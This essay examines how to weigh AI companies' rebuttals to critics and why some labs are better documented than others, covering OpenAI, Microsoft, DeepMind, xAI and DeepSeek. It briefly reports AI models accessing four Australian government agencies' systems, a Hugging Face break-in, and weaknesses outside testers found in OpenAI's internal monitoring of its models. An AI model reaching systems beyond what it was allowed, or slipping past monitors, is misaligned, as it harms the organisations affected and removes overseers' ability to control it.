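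Silence often has an innocent explanation. Employment law can limit what a company reveals about a former employee, lawyers discourage comment during a lawsuit, and describing a security flaw can help attackers. After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board followed legal advice to keep quiet, even though it had Ilya Sutskever's memos. The legal excuse is weaker when a company discusses the parts of a dispute that favour it.

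A spokesperson can also answer a question about past conduct by describing present policy. Daniel Kokotajlo and other former employees accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics to keep people quiet. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told Roose that staff had "avenues" for raising concerns, including an anonymous hotline. That doesn't rebut the accusation, since a company can run a hotline and still threaten people who leave.

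Companies can also avoid a charge by attacking the accuser's motive. OpenAI countersued Elon Musk in April 2025, accusing him of "bad-faith tactics" to slow its business for his own benefit, Fortune reported. Musk owned a competitor, but his reasons for suing had no bearing on whether OpenAI had kept its promises as a nonprofit, though motive matters more when a claim depends on the accuser's word.

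A company may correct a report, ideally with a record that shows the error. OpenAI tried this when it gave The New Yorker the minutes of a disputed board vote, but the minutes proved very little.

Finally, a company can admit the charge. In September 2026 OpenAI apologised to Australia and named four government agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company has little reason to admit this if it isn't true. Admitting a specific act also does a company more damage than agreeing with a general warning, as Dario Amodei did with Jacob Coxon's.

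Companies often attach a promise to an admission. Earlier that month OpenAI had confirmed an incident involving a German wiki and said that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing such events. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the reporting deadlines in the European code OpenAI had signed did not cover this kind of event. OpenAI's promise did have a date, so outsiders could check whether the company kept it.

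### Microsoft's test in India

On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the reply was authentic, but it resembled what reporters got from the new Bing search engine three months later. Microsoft then said Sydney was an old codename for a feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. This explained the name but did not identify the model the user had talked to.

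In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran with OpenAI to review powerful models before release. Microsoft said several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. A reader would naturally assume that nobody outside the two companies had used GPT-4 before the review.

Kokotajlo told Roose he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Shaw denied this before publication, saying Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

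After the article appeared, Shaw reversed himself. He said that after more research, Microsoft had found that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial with a limited number of users.) The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations. The company had confirmed the two main ones, about the model and the missing review, but Shaw's quoted statements did not address the charge that the board failed to act once it knew.

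Microsoft's denial was wrong, although the usual rules for weighing evidence favoured it. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, while Microsoft had the logs and issued a specific denial through a named spokesman. But spokespeople are usually second-hand witnesses too. Shaw was presumably repeating what colleagues had told him, and "after more research" suggests that they hadn't looked hard enough at first. He may have made an honest mistake. A denial issued on a reporter's deadline therefore deserves less trust than one that follows a proper search, and it helps if the company explains what it checked.

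The reversal also reached fewer readers than the denial. The NZ Herald's republished copy of the original article includes Shaw's denial but not his second statement.

### What Altman knew about the equity clause

Altman answered Vox's first article on OpenAI's exit agreements the day after it appeared, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity that should never have been there. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

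No one has produced a case that contradicts the first claim, but the claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), Jacob Hilton wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The second claim was an admission, and the documents confirm it.

Within days, Vox obtained incorporation documents for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and they cast doubt on the third claim. Several passages gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed the documents as chief executive on 10 April 2023.

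Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know about the clause. Business Insider was more careful, reporting that the documents called his claim not to have known into question. A signature shows that someone had the chance to read a document, but busy executives sign legal papers on their lawyers' advice. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Altman's signature would appear if he knew about the clause, and a 60% chance if he didn't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, which would raise a reader's estimate that he knew from 50% to 61%.

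Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is in a more awkward position because, according to the Vox passage that Hasnain quotes, he had signed a termination letter that plainly told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Kwon told staff that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier, and that "the fact that it went this long before the catch is on me". But a condition in a letter to one person is harder to overlook than a clause in incorporation papers.

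In 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov could say first-hand what Altman had told staff, but to know it was a lie, he would also have needed evidence of what Altman knew at the time. If that evidence was the signature Vox had already published, the declaration adds little.

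Altman's claim is therefore doubtful but not disproved. Emails from the lawyers who drafted the papers, or a complaint about the clause that reached him before May 2024, could settle it. Even if he was telling the truth, he signed papers that put employees' savings at risk and did not find out what they allowed.

### Rushed testing of GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into one week to meet a May launch date. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited staff to a party celebrating the model before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said in the article, which the Sun Journal republished.

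Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking for the company but anonymously, confirmed that the tests took a week. He called this sufficient but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He said the team had told itself "Let's not do it again" and was rethinking its approach.

OpenAI's own representative confirmed the central fact, but whether a week was enough remained in dispute. Held's phrase is hard to test because nobody had defined "cutting corners." It could mean skipping a test, using fewer testers, or giving reviewers too little time to read the results.

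The representative's account was more useful than Held's because he described specific decisions. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the new one produced alarming results. The team held practice runs and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

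If he was right, OpenAI took the tests more seriously than the party suggests. The critics had expected the model to pass, so their complaint was more about the procedure than this model. But a fallback helps only if reviewers have time to notice a problem, and the warning to the advisory group implies that they didn't have much. Comparing the test plan from before OpenAI set the launch date with a log of the tests the team ran would show whether any were dropped or shortened.

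Held also said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times again reported that the company was rushing its safety tests. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because both articles relied on insiders who may have had stricter standards than their managers. The number of days between the final version of each model and its release would be better evidence.

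### OpenAI's answers to The New Yorker

Four days after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation in April 2026, Altman responded on his blog, calling the article "incendiary". In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he also said he was not proud of being "conflict-averse" or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board, and apologised to people he had hurt. These admissions are about his character and don't confirm or deny any particular event. He was writing hours after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house, which is a good reason not to answer a long article point by point.

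He and OpenAI gave more specific answers before publication. One charge concerned a vote on turning OpenAI into a capped-profit company. Farrow and Marantz reported that Holden Karnofsky, then a director, voted against the change, according to notes made at the time. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might invite an investigation into the new structure. The official record then listed him as abstaining, apparently without his consent.

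OpenAI replied that several employees remembered Karnofsky abstaining, and it supplied the minutes, which recorded an abstention. The minutes don't help settle the question, because the charge was that someone had changed them, and they would then record an abstention whether or not he had abstained. Earlier drafts, the lawyer's emails or any objection from Karnofsky when he saw the minutes would be much better evidence. The employees' memories are some evidence, although OpenAI did not name the employees. Karnofsky's own account would also call for some caution, because he has family ties to Anthropic.

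According to Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela that he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela called in the executive, who denied saying so. Altman then denied making the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange.

Altman remembered complaining only of "political behavior", so he agreed that he had confronted the Amodeis but disputed the word "coup". In the reply that Zvi quotes, he did not address the more damaging claim, that he had denied a statement moments after making it. The executive would be the best witness, since both the Amodeis and Altman have companies to protect.

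The reporters also described a secret pact from the time Altman became chief executive, under which he would resign if both Greg Brockman and Sutskever thought it necessary. Altman disputed this description and said he had taken the job only because he was asked to. Brockman called the arrangement informal and "purely altruistic". But all three men confirmed that it existed, which left only its purpose in dispute.

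OpenAI's defence against a fourth charge was less consistent. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI executives had considered making world powers, including China and Russia, compete to fund the company's technology in its early years. OpenAI said this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Marantz told WNYC Studios that another defence was that the executives had talked about giving the technology away, not selling it. Either defence could be true, but neither contradicts the report that executives raised the plan with a potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked of quitting.

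### When the company had a point

The New Yorker investigation reported that the Superalignment team had been dissolved and that a representative did not recognise the term "existential safety". Readers might also have concluded that OpenAI had stopped working on the problem, which its staff could fairly dispute.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the alignment team "continues to exist" and was among the company's largest research programmes and biggest users of computing power. When asked whether people there worked on existential safety, roon said they did so "no more or less than the original superalignment team", and gave examples such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models. Roon was a member of the team, and so had first-hand knowledge of its work but also a reason to defend it.

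Zvi, who is scathing about Altman, accepted that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment work but thought it unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. The article's facts were right, but the conclusion that OpenAI had abandoned alignment research was overstated. OpenAI's own representative had helped create that impression. None of this addresses the older charge that the Superalignment team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

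Altman also seems to have been right about part of his quarrel with Musk. He said in his blog post that he was proud of refusing Musk sole control of OpenAI, and Zvi thought that The New Yorker's reporting on their split fitted Altman's version and not Musk's. The rumours about Altman's private life did not hold up either, and Farrow told WNYC Studios that they had distracted from better-founded criticism.

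An outlet can also introduce errors when it retells another's work, and a company can correct those errors without answering the original report. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* attributed a criticism to a former researcher called "Daniel Kokotajlo Wainwright", apparently merging Daniel Kokotajlo with Carroll Wainwright, another former employee. OpenAI could truthfully say that it never employed anyone by that name, but that would not refute the criticism.

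### Questions to ask of a rebuttal

The first thing to check is which words of the charge the company denies, if any. Farrow and Marantz described a call in which Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, seemed to make a veiled threat to Murati about her reputation. Kushner's representative said that this account did not "convey full context", a response that disputes neither that the call took place nor what he said.

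Who gives the answer also matters. Altman can say firsthand what he knew about the equity clause, whereas a spokesperson can only repeat what Altman said. A named person risks more by lying than an anonymous one, although the anonymous representative was more candid than Held about GPT-4o. If a spokesperson is speaking for engineers, a reporter can ask which engineers checked the records.

The next question is what document would settle the matter, and whether the company has offered it. The document must be one that would read differently if the charge were false, which rules out the minutes of Karnofsky's vote. A company may have good reasons not to publish test logs or legal advice, but it could still let a reporter or an outside reviewer read them. If it refuses that too, its denial is only as credible as the person who gave it.

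## Why some AI companies are far better documented than others

Eleven of the thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter worked, or had worked, at OpenAI. The company is also the subject of two books from 2025, a watchdog dossier, The New Yorker's investigation and a trial at which former directors testified under oath. Anthropic drew little public criticism from departing staff until 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both companies resigned publicly within about a week of each other that February. Outsiders know much less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and less still about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

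The number of damaging stories about an AI company depends partly on how many people leave, what they expected when they joined, who sues the company and where it is based. A ranking by that number would put OpenAI last and DeepSeek first, but it would reflect these factors as well as how the companies behave.

### Who leaves, and why they joined

Former employees do most of the talking, so a company that loses more people has more potential critics. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives Zeki's figures for how fast each lab's research and engineering staff grew and how many people it hired for each one who left. Together they allow a rough estimate of turnover. If a lab hires *h* people for every leaver, and its staff grows by a share *g* in a year, then the leavers, as a share of staff at the start of the year, are

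*g / (h − 1)*

| Lab | Average yearly growth since 2022 | Hires per leaver | Estimated leavers per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 21 |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12 (mid-2023) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 (mid-2026) | 27 |

On these figures, OpenAI lost researchers at about three times Anthropic's rate, which would have given it more critics even if people leaving the two companies were equally unhappy. The estimates combine growth over several years with hiring in a single period, so they could be far off. The last estimate is probably too high if DeepMind's growth has slowed. Anthropic also grew so fast that around six in ten of its researchers at the end of a typical year had joined that year, and newcomers have had less time to become disillusioned.

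Turnover explains only part of the difference. Meta hired only three people for every person who left in 2025, yet few of its former researchers are well known for criticising its work on frontier models.

How well a company is documented also depends on what people joined it to do. OpenAI recruited many early employees who cared about safety, and most of its later critics came from that group. xAI had few such employees. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two sources who said xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. It reports that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. A company that hires very few safety researchers will rarely have one resign in protest, so counting such resignations can make the least careful company look like the best. Contracts can also limit public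 criticism, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024.

### Founders, lawsuits and press offices

Altman's dismissal and return gave reporters a dramatic story about a famous person. But fame can't be the whole explanation, because Elon Musk is more famous than Altman and xAI is much less well documented than OpenAI.

Reporters drawn to a company by its founder tend to write about the founder. Sebastian Mallaby's book on Demis Hassabis reveals that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. This is good evidence of how much the founders wanted independence, but it doesn't show how DeepMind's managers treat a researcher who wants to postpone a launch.

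Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents that reporters have no power to demand, but only if someone has the money and a reason to sue. OpenAI was sued by Elon Musk, a billionaire co-founder who ran a competing company, and Meta was sued by New Mexico's attorney general. Each plaintiff sought what their case required, so the court evidence on OpenAI is mostly about Altman's honesty, and the evidence on Meta is mostly about child safety.

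DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers are also part of very large companies with experienced press offices. A Google spokesperson answered most of the complaints in Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, whereas Musk and xAI did not respond to the Washington Post. A good press office may persuade reporters to drop or soften some stories, but outsiders cannot know how many were dropped.

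### Promises and the military contracts

A broken promise is easy to report, because a reporter can print the promise next to what the company did. OpenAI promised to work for the benefit of humanity, and Anthropic presents itself as careful, so critics have more to quote from them than from companies that promise less.

The Pentagon contracts of 2026 show this fairly well, because several companies made much the same deal. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies with similar agreements. But the protests it describes were at Google, which had promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and removed that promise from its website in February 2025.

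She mentions no protest at xAI. Its staff may not have objected, may have been afraid to, or may never have expected anything else. Google also has a longer history of staff protest and many more employees, so the abandoned promise probably explains only part of the difference.

### Google DeepMind

Alex Turner resigned in June 2026 over the contract, after more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recounts sending a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign and largely ignored his warnings that it would. In a shorter version, posted as turntrout, he points out that Hassabis, the chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

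Readers can check the pledge against the contract's reported terms, but they can't check what managers told Turner. He admits this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* and tells readers to weight his descriptions accordingly. He also explains that he left out private material that would have helped his case. Turner was glad that Dean had left Google in August, but noted that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon deal. These concessions make him a more credible witness, though he remains a committed opponent of military AI.

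Other evidence suggests his objections were widely shared. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, while the company was still negotiating the contract. More than 600 employees eventually signed. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" while still working there.

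In May some of DeepMind's British staff asked the company to recognise two unions. They wanted Google to restore its old promise, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. One of the unions reported that 98% of its members at DeepMind supported the bid. That figure covers only the union's members, not staff in general, as the headline on Nolan's article implied. The bid covered about 1,000 people, so if 200 of them belonged to the union (an invented figure), 98% support would be less than a fifth of the staff. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

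DeepMind has also made it harder for its researchers to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share work that might help competitors or make Google's own models look bad, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. All these articles draw on one newspaper report, but that report had a fairly good number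 of sources, and the lab's reply did not deny the new rules.

DeepMind's publication rules are evidence about its culture, and they are also one reason such evidence is scarce. If researchers can't publish a paper about a flaw in Gemini, outsiders lose a source that doesn't depend on anyone resigning or leaking.

Nolan's article on burnout is about morale rather than safety, and relies on three current employees and one former one. An engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and the former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen", which Google disputed. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, which the engineers blamed on the company's neglect of coding abilities. The delays are therefore weak evidence that the lab waits until its tests are finished before releasing a model.

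### Meta

The best evidence on Meta comes from the leaked chatbot rules and the emails in New Mexico's lawsuit. These documents concern consumer products and reveal little about how the researchers building Meta's most capable models handle risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

Some former Meta employees speak publicly about AI, but not always about Meta. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI there until 2023, told the Washington Post that AI companies were relaxing their limits on realistic images of people to show that they were gaining users. He was discussing the industry several years after leaving Meta, so his remark is weak evidence about Meta's current culture.

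### xAI

The Washington Post's account of xAI is the most detailed. It is based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network. The reporters obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". They verified source code that instructed one of Grok's companion characters to be extremely jealous and expect the user's "undivided adoration".

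Two of the sources said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Safety staff at X also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. The warnings proved correct. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that in 11 days around the new year, Grok generated 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to depict children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. The safety teams' messages would show who received the warnings and when, which matters more than whether the managers remember them.

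Two former employees gave The Verge a similar account in February 2026, after half of xAI's founders had left. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* includes the quote "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" but doesn't make clear who said it. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up work. In response to the claim that xAI had no working safety team, he said "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He didn't dispute the size of the team in that reply.

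Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who rose to a leadership position, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX on 9 June 2026. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025 just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim blames Ba, claiming that Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions. The Verge's source had said almost the opposite, that Musk himself regarded safety measures as censorship.

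Kim's version is more credible because it is kinder to Musk than an attack on the company would need to be. It may also suit his case, since a manager who defied the company's own policy is an easier target. Both accounts could be partly true if Musk approved of tests for weapons and cyberattacks but disliked limits on sexual or offensive content. According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), Ba was in charge of both research and safety until he left in February 2026, so his emails with Kim and Musk would be the best evidence of who refused what.

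Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety shortly before he sued. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had advised xAI and defended its testing of Grok 4, so the organisation has ties to both sides of the argument. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a former xAI engineer described Grok's risks and his own dismissal at a New York City Council hearing in October. The engineer was probably Kim, in which case the hearing publicised his account without adding a second witness.

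More insiders may speak publicly. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator lost their jobs in one week of layoffs. Some of them may know how the company responded to the scandal over sexual images.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Distance and language limit what English-speaking readers learn about Chinese labs. A reporter in San Francisco can meet OpenAI employees at a party but probably knows nobody at DeepSeek, and may miss what its former staff write in Chinese.

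The Chinese state also applies pressure. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* describes a 2025 report by The Information that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

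In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) adds that China had also stopped the founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought, from leaving the country. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not specify how many people the limits covered.

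Most of this coverage goes back to two reports, and one retelling contains an error. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates DeepSeek's restrictions to early 2026, about a year too late.

These reports describe limits on travel rather than speech, but an engineer who can't leave the country without permission has good reason not to annoy the people who grant it. The restrictions show how much the government values DeepSeek's secrets, but they show almost nothing about whether its managers listen when an employee thinks a model is unsafe.

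### Rates, and the meaning of silence

Comparing rates rather than totals removes some of the distortion, but the result depends on the denominator. Four current OpenAI employees, 0.4% of its staff, signed the "Right to Warn" letter. More than 600 Google employees signed the letter about military work, which is about 0.3% of Google's staff of somewhat under 200,000. If nearly all of them worked at DeepMind, which has roughly 10,000 people on LinkedIn, the share would be closer to 6%. The right denominator is the number of people who had a realistic chance to sign, and only the organisers might know that.

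To interpret a company's lack of public critics, we have to estimate how likely that silence would be if something were wrong. Suppose again that 2% of staff have a serious grievance at a healthy lab and 10% at a troubled one, and that people decide independently whether to speak.

| Staff | Share of aggrieved staff who speak | Chance of no critics, healthy lab | Chance of no critics, troubled lab | Likelihood ratio for "healthy" |
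|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.00003% | 160,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 20 | 82% | 37% | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 1.02 |

Complete silence from a large lab whose staff can speak freely would be overwhelming evidence that the lab is healthy, but it would also be very surprising. At a small lab whose staff have a lot to fear, silence is likely whether or not the lab is healthy, so a reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is healthy should still think so, to within a few points, after hearing nothing. The lack of DeepSeek whistleblowers is therefore no reason to think better of DeepSeek.

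### Scoring every company's written promises

Another correction is to apply the same test to every company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, does this for the safety frameworks of twelve companies. It scores them from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower on risk culture, meaning practices that make staff aware of risk in their daily work. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, both scored 90% on provisions for speaking up.

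| Company | Whole framework | Risk governance | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or lower |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or lower |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 75% |

These scores measure written promises, not behaviour. xAI earned its 75% by publishing a framework in August 2025 that promised to protect whistleblowers. If Kim's account is right, Ba fired him the following month for raising safety concerns. xAI also scored 50% on risk culture, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. It had already promised to share its safety test results when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

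The scores can also be too harsh. OpenAI got only 25% for speaking up because its framework contains no promise to protect people from retaliation. The researchers looked at no other documents, so OpenAI got no credit for the whistleblowing policy it had published separately. DeepMind's low score similarly shows that its framework is vague, not that its managers punish dissent.

G42's high score calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. The researchers disclosed this and suggested that less prominent companies might also do well because they face less pressure to keep their promises. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on a policy the company replaced in February 2026.

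Even when all the companies are judged by the same test, their ranking depends on which test is used. Meta scored just above DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a website whose scores also cover research and other safety practices, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have no scores because they had published no frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral had none either, although both had promised to publish one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Their missing frameworks are at least evidence that they broke a promise, one that DeepSeek and Alibaba never made.

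## Reconciling conflicting accounts: the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

When a company and its former employees contradict each other, it is tempting to believe whichever side one already trusted. A slower procedure often shows that they disagree about less than it seems:

1. Put the events in order.
2. List what both sides accept.
3. Split the dispute into separate questions.
4. Ask who has first-hand knowledge of each.
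5. Look for records made at the time.
6. Work out what each explanation predicts.
7. Judge each question separately, and state what remains unknown.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang is a good test case because both sides have made several statements and few other people know what happened. Korbak and Balesni were safety researchers, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. In 2025 the three co-wrote a paper on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They argued that reading this text can reveal some dangerous behaviour, but warned that the method is imperfect and could stop working.

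All three came from organisations that study AI safety or test models. According to 新智元's *奥特曼开掉3人，OpenAI又出大事了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Korbak and Wang had worked at the British government's AI safety institute, Korbak had also worked at Anthropic, and Balesni came from Apollo Research, which tests models.

### The order of events

- *21 July to 11 August 2026.* METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system. METR found weaknesses, and OpenAI replied that it had patched those that affected systems in use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).
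- *26 August.* METR and Redwood published their separate report on the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for it, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation.
- *1 September.* The Information reported that the design of OpenAI's Astra model could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about the design.
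- *12 September.* Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access.
- *By 1 October.* OpenAI fired the three, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news.
- *7 October.* A research leader at OpenAI sent staff a memo about the dismissals.
- *8 October.* The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each posted a personal account on X.
- *9 October.* OpenAI defended the dismissals publicly.
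- *22 October.* The Journal published a longer investigation, which described messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence that OpenAI fired the safety researchers for embarrassing it, because the company had so many safety disputes that summer that a dismissal on almost any date would have closely followed one. It would be more useful to know when OpenAI's investigation began, which OpenAI did not say in its statements. If it began in early September, OpenAI may have been looking for The Information's source. If it began with a routine security check in the spring, the Astra report can't have prompted it.

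### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired all three researchers in the same week and that their work involved outside safety groups. The company had invited METR in, so Korbak's job included sharing some sensitive information.

The three researchers and OpenAI also agree, at least in their statements, about what the company should do next. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with people outside the company. In the memo of 7 October, which OpenAI gave to NPR, the research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. OpenAI repeated this publicly two days later.

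OpenAI gave up little by agreeing, because it had already promised most of this. But the agreement narrows the dispute to what the three did and why OpenAI fired them for it, since neither side was openly arguing for an end to outside evaluation.

### Four questions in one dispute

At least four questions are tangled together:

- Did the three break a rule?
- Did OpenAI normally enforce that rule?
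- Was the violation the real reason for firing them?
- Did their colleagues become afraid to speak?

OpenAI mostly answered the first question and the researchers mostly answered the third and fourth, so each side can seem to refute the other when they are addressing different questions. The second question got the least attention, although the answer to the third depends heavily on it.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang's accounts

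Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he had heard only one reason, "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing.

Korbak is a first-hand witness to what the head of safety told him, but not to how the company reached its decision. He added that "talking to METR was my job". That is a good answer to a complaint that he talked to METR at all, but a weaker one to a complaint about how he did so, which could mean using an unapproved app or sharing a file that METR had no permission to see.

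Balesni described a similar exit call, in which OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and wrote that he never had. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter adds that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". So he shared materials after deciding, alone or with others, which details were sensitive.

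Balesni's denial doesn't fully answer OpenAI's charge. On 1 October a spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Someone can break a procedure without revealing a secret, for example by sending a harmless document without the required approval. Balesni may therefore have broken OpenAI's rules without giving away anything important.

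Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and never removed it, though she asked the IT department to do so when she no longer needed it. This explains why she could open the mailbox, but it doesn't establish whether she kept reading it after the recruiting ended, or whether she did so on purpose.

OpenAI had not disclosed specific reasons for any of the dismissals, so it counts in favour of Wang's candour that she made the accusation against her public. Her request to IT should be easy to find. If it was dated months before her dismissal, it is much less likely that she wanted to keep the access in order to snoop.

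Forlini reports that the three also used the letter to deny a different charge, that they had told The Information about the concerns over Astra. They were responding to "various versions of events" that they said were circulating among OpenAI's staff, rather than to an accusation in the company's public statements. Their expertise made them natural suspects, but dozens of other people may have known about the design. A guilty person would probably deny the leak too, so the denial is only slight evidence of their innocence. The Information's reporters know who their sources were but have good reason never to reveal them.

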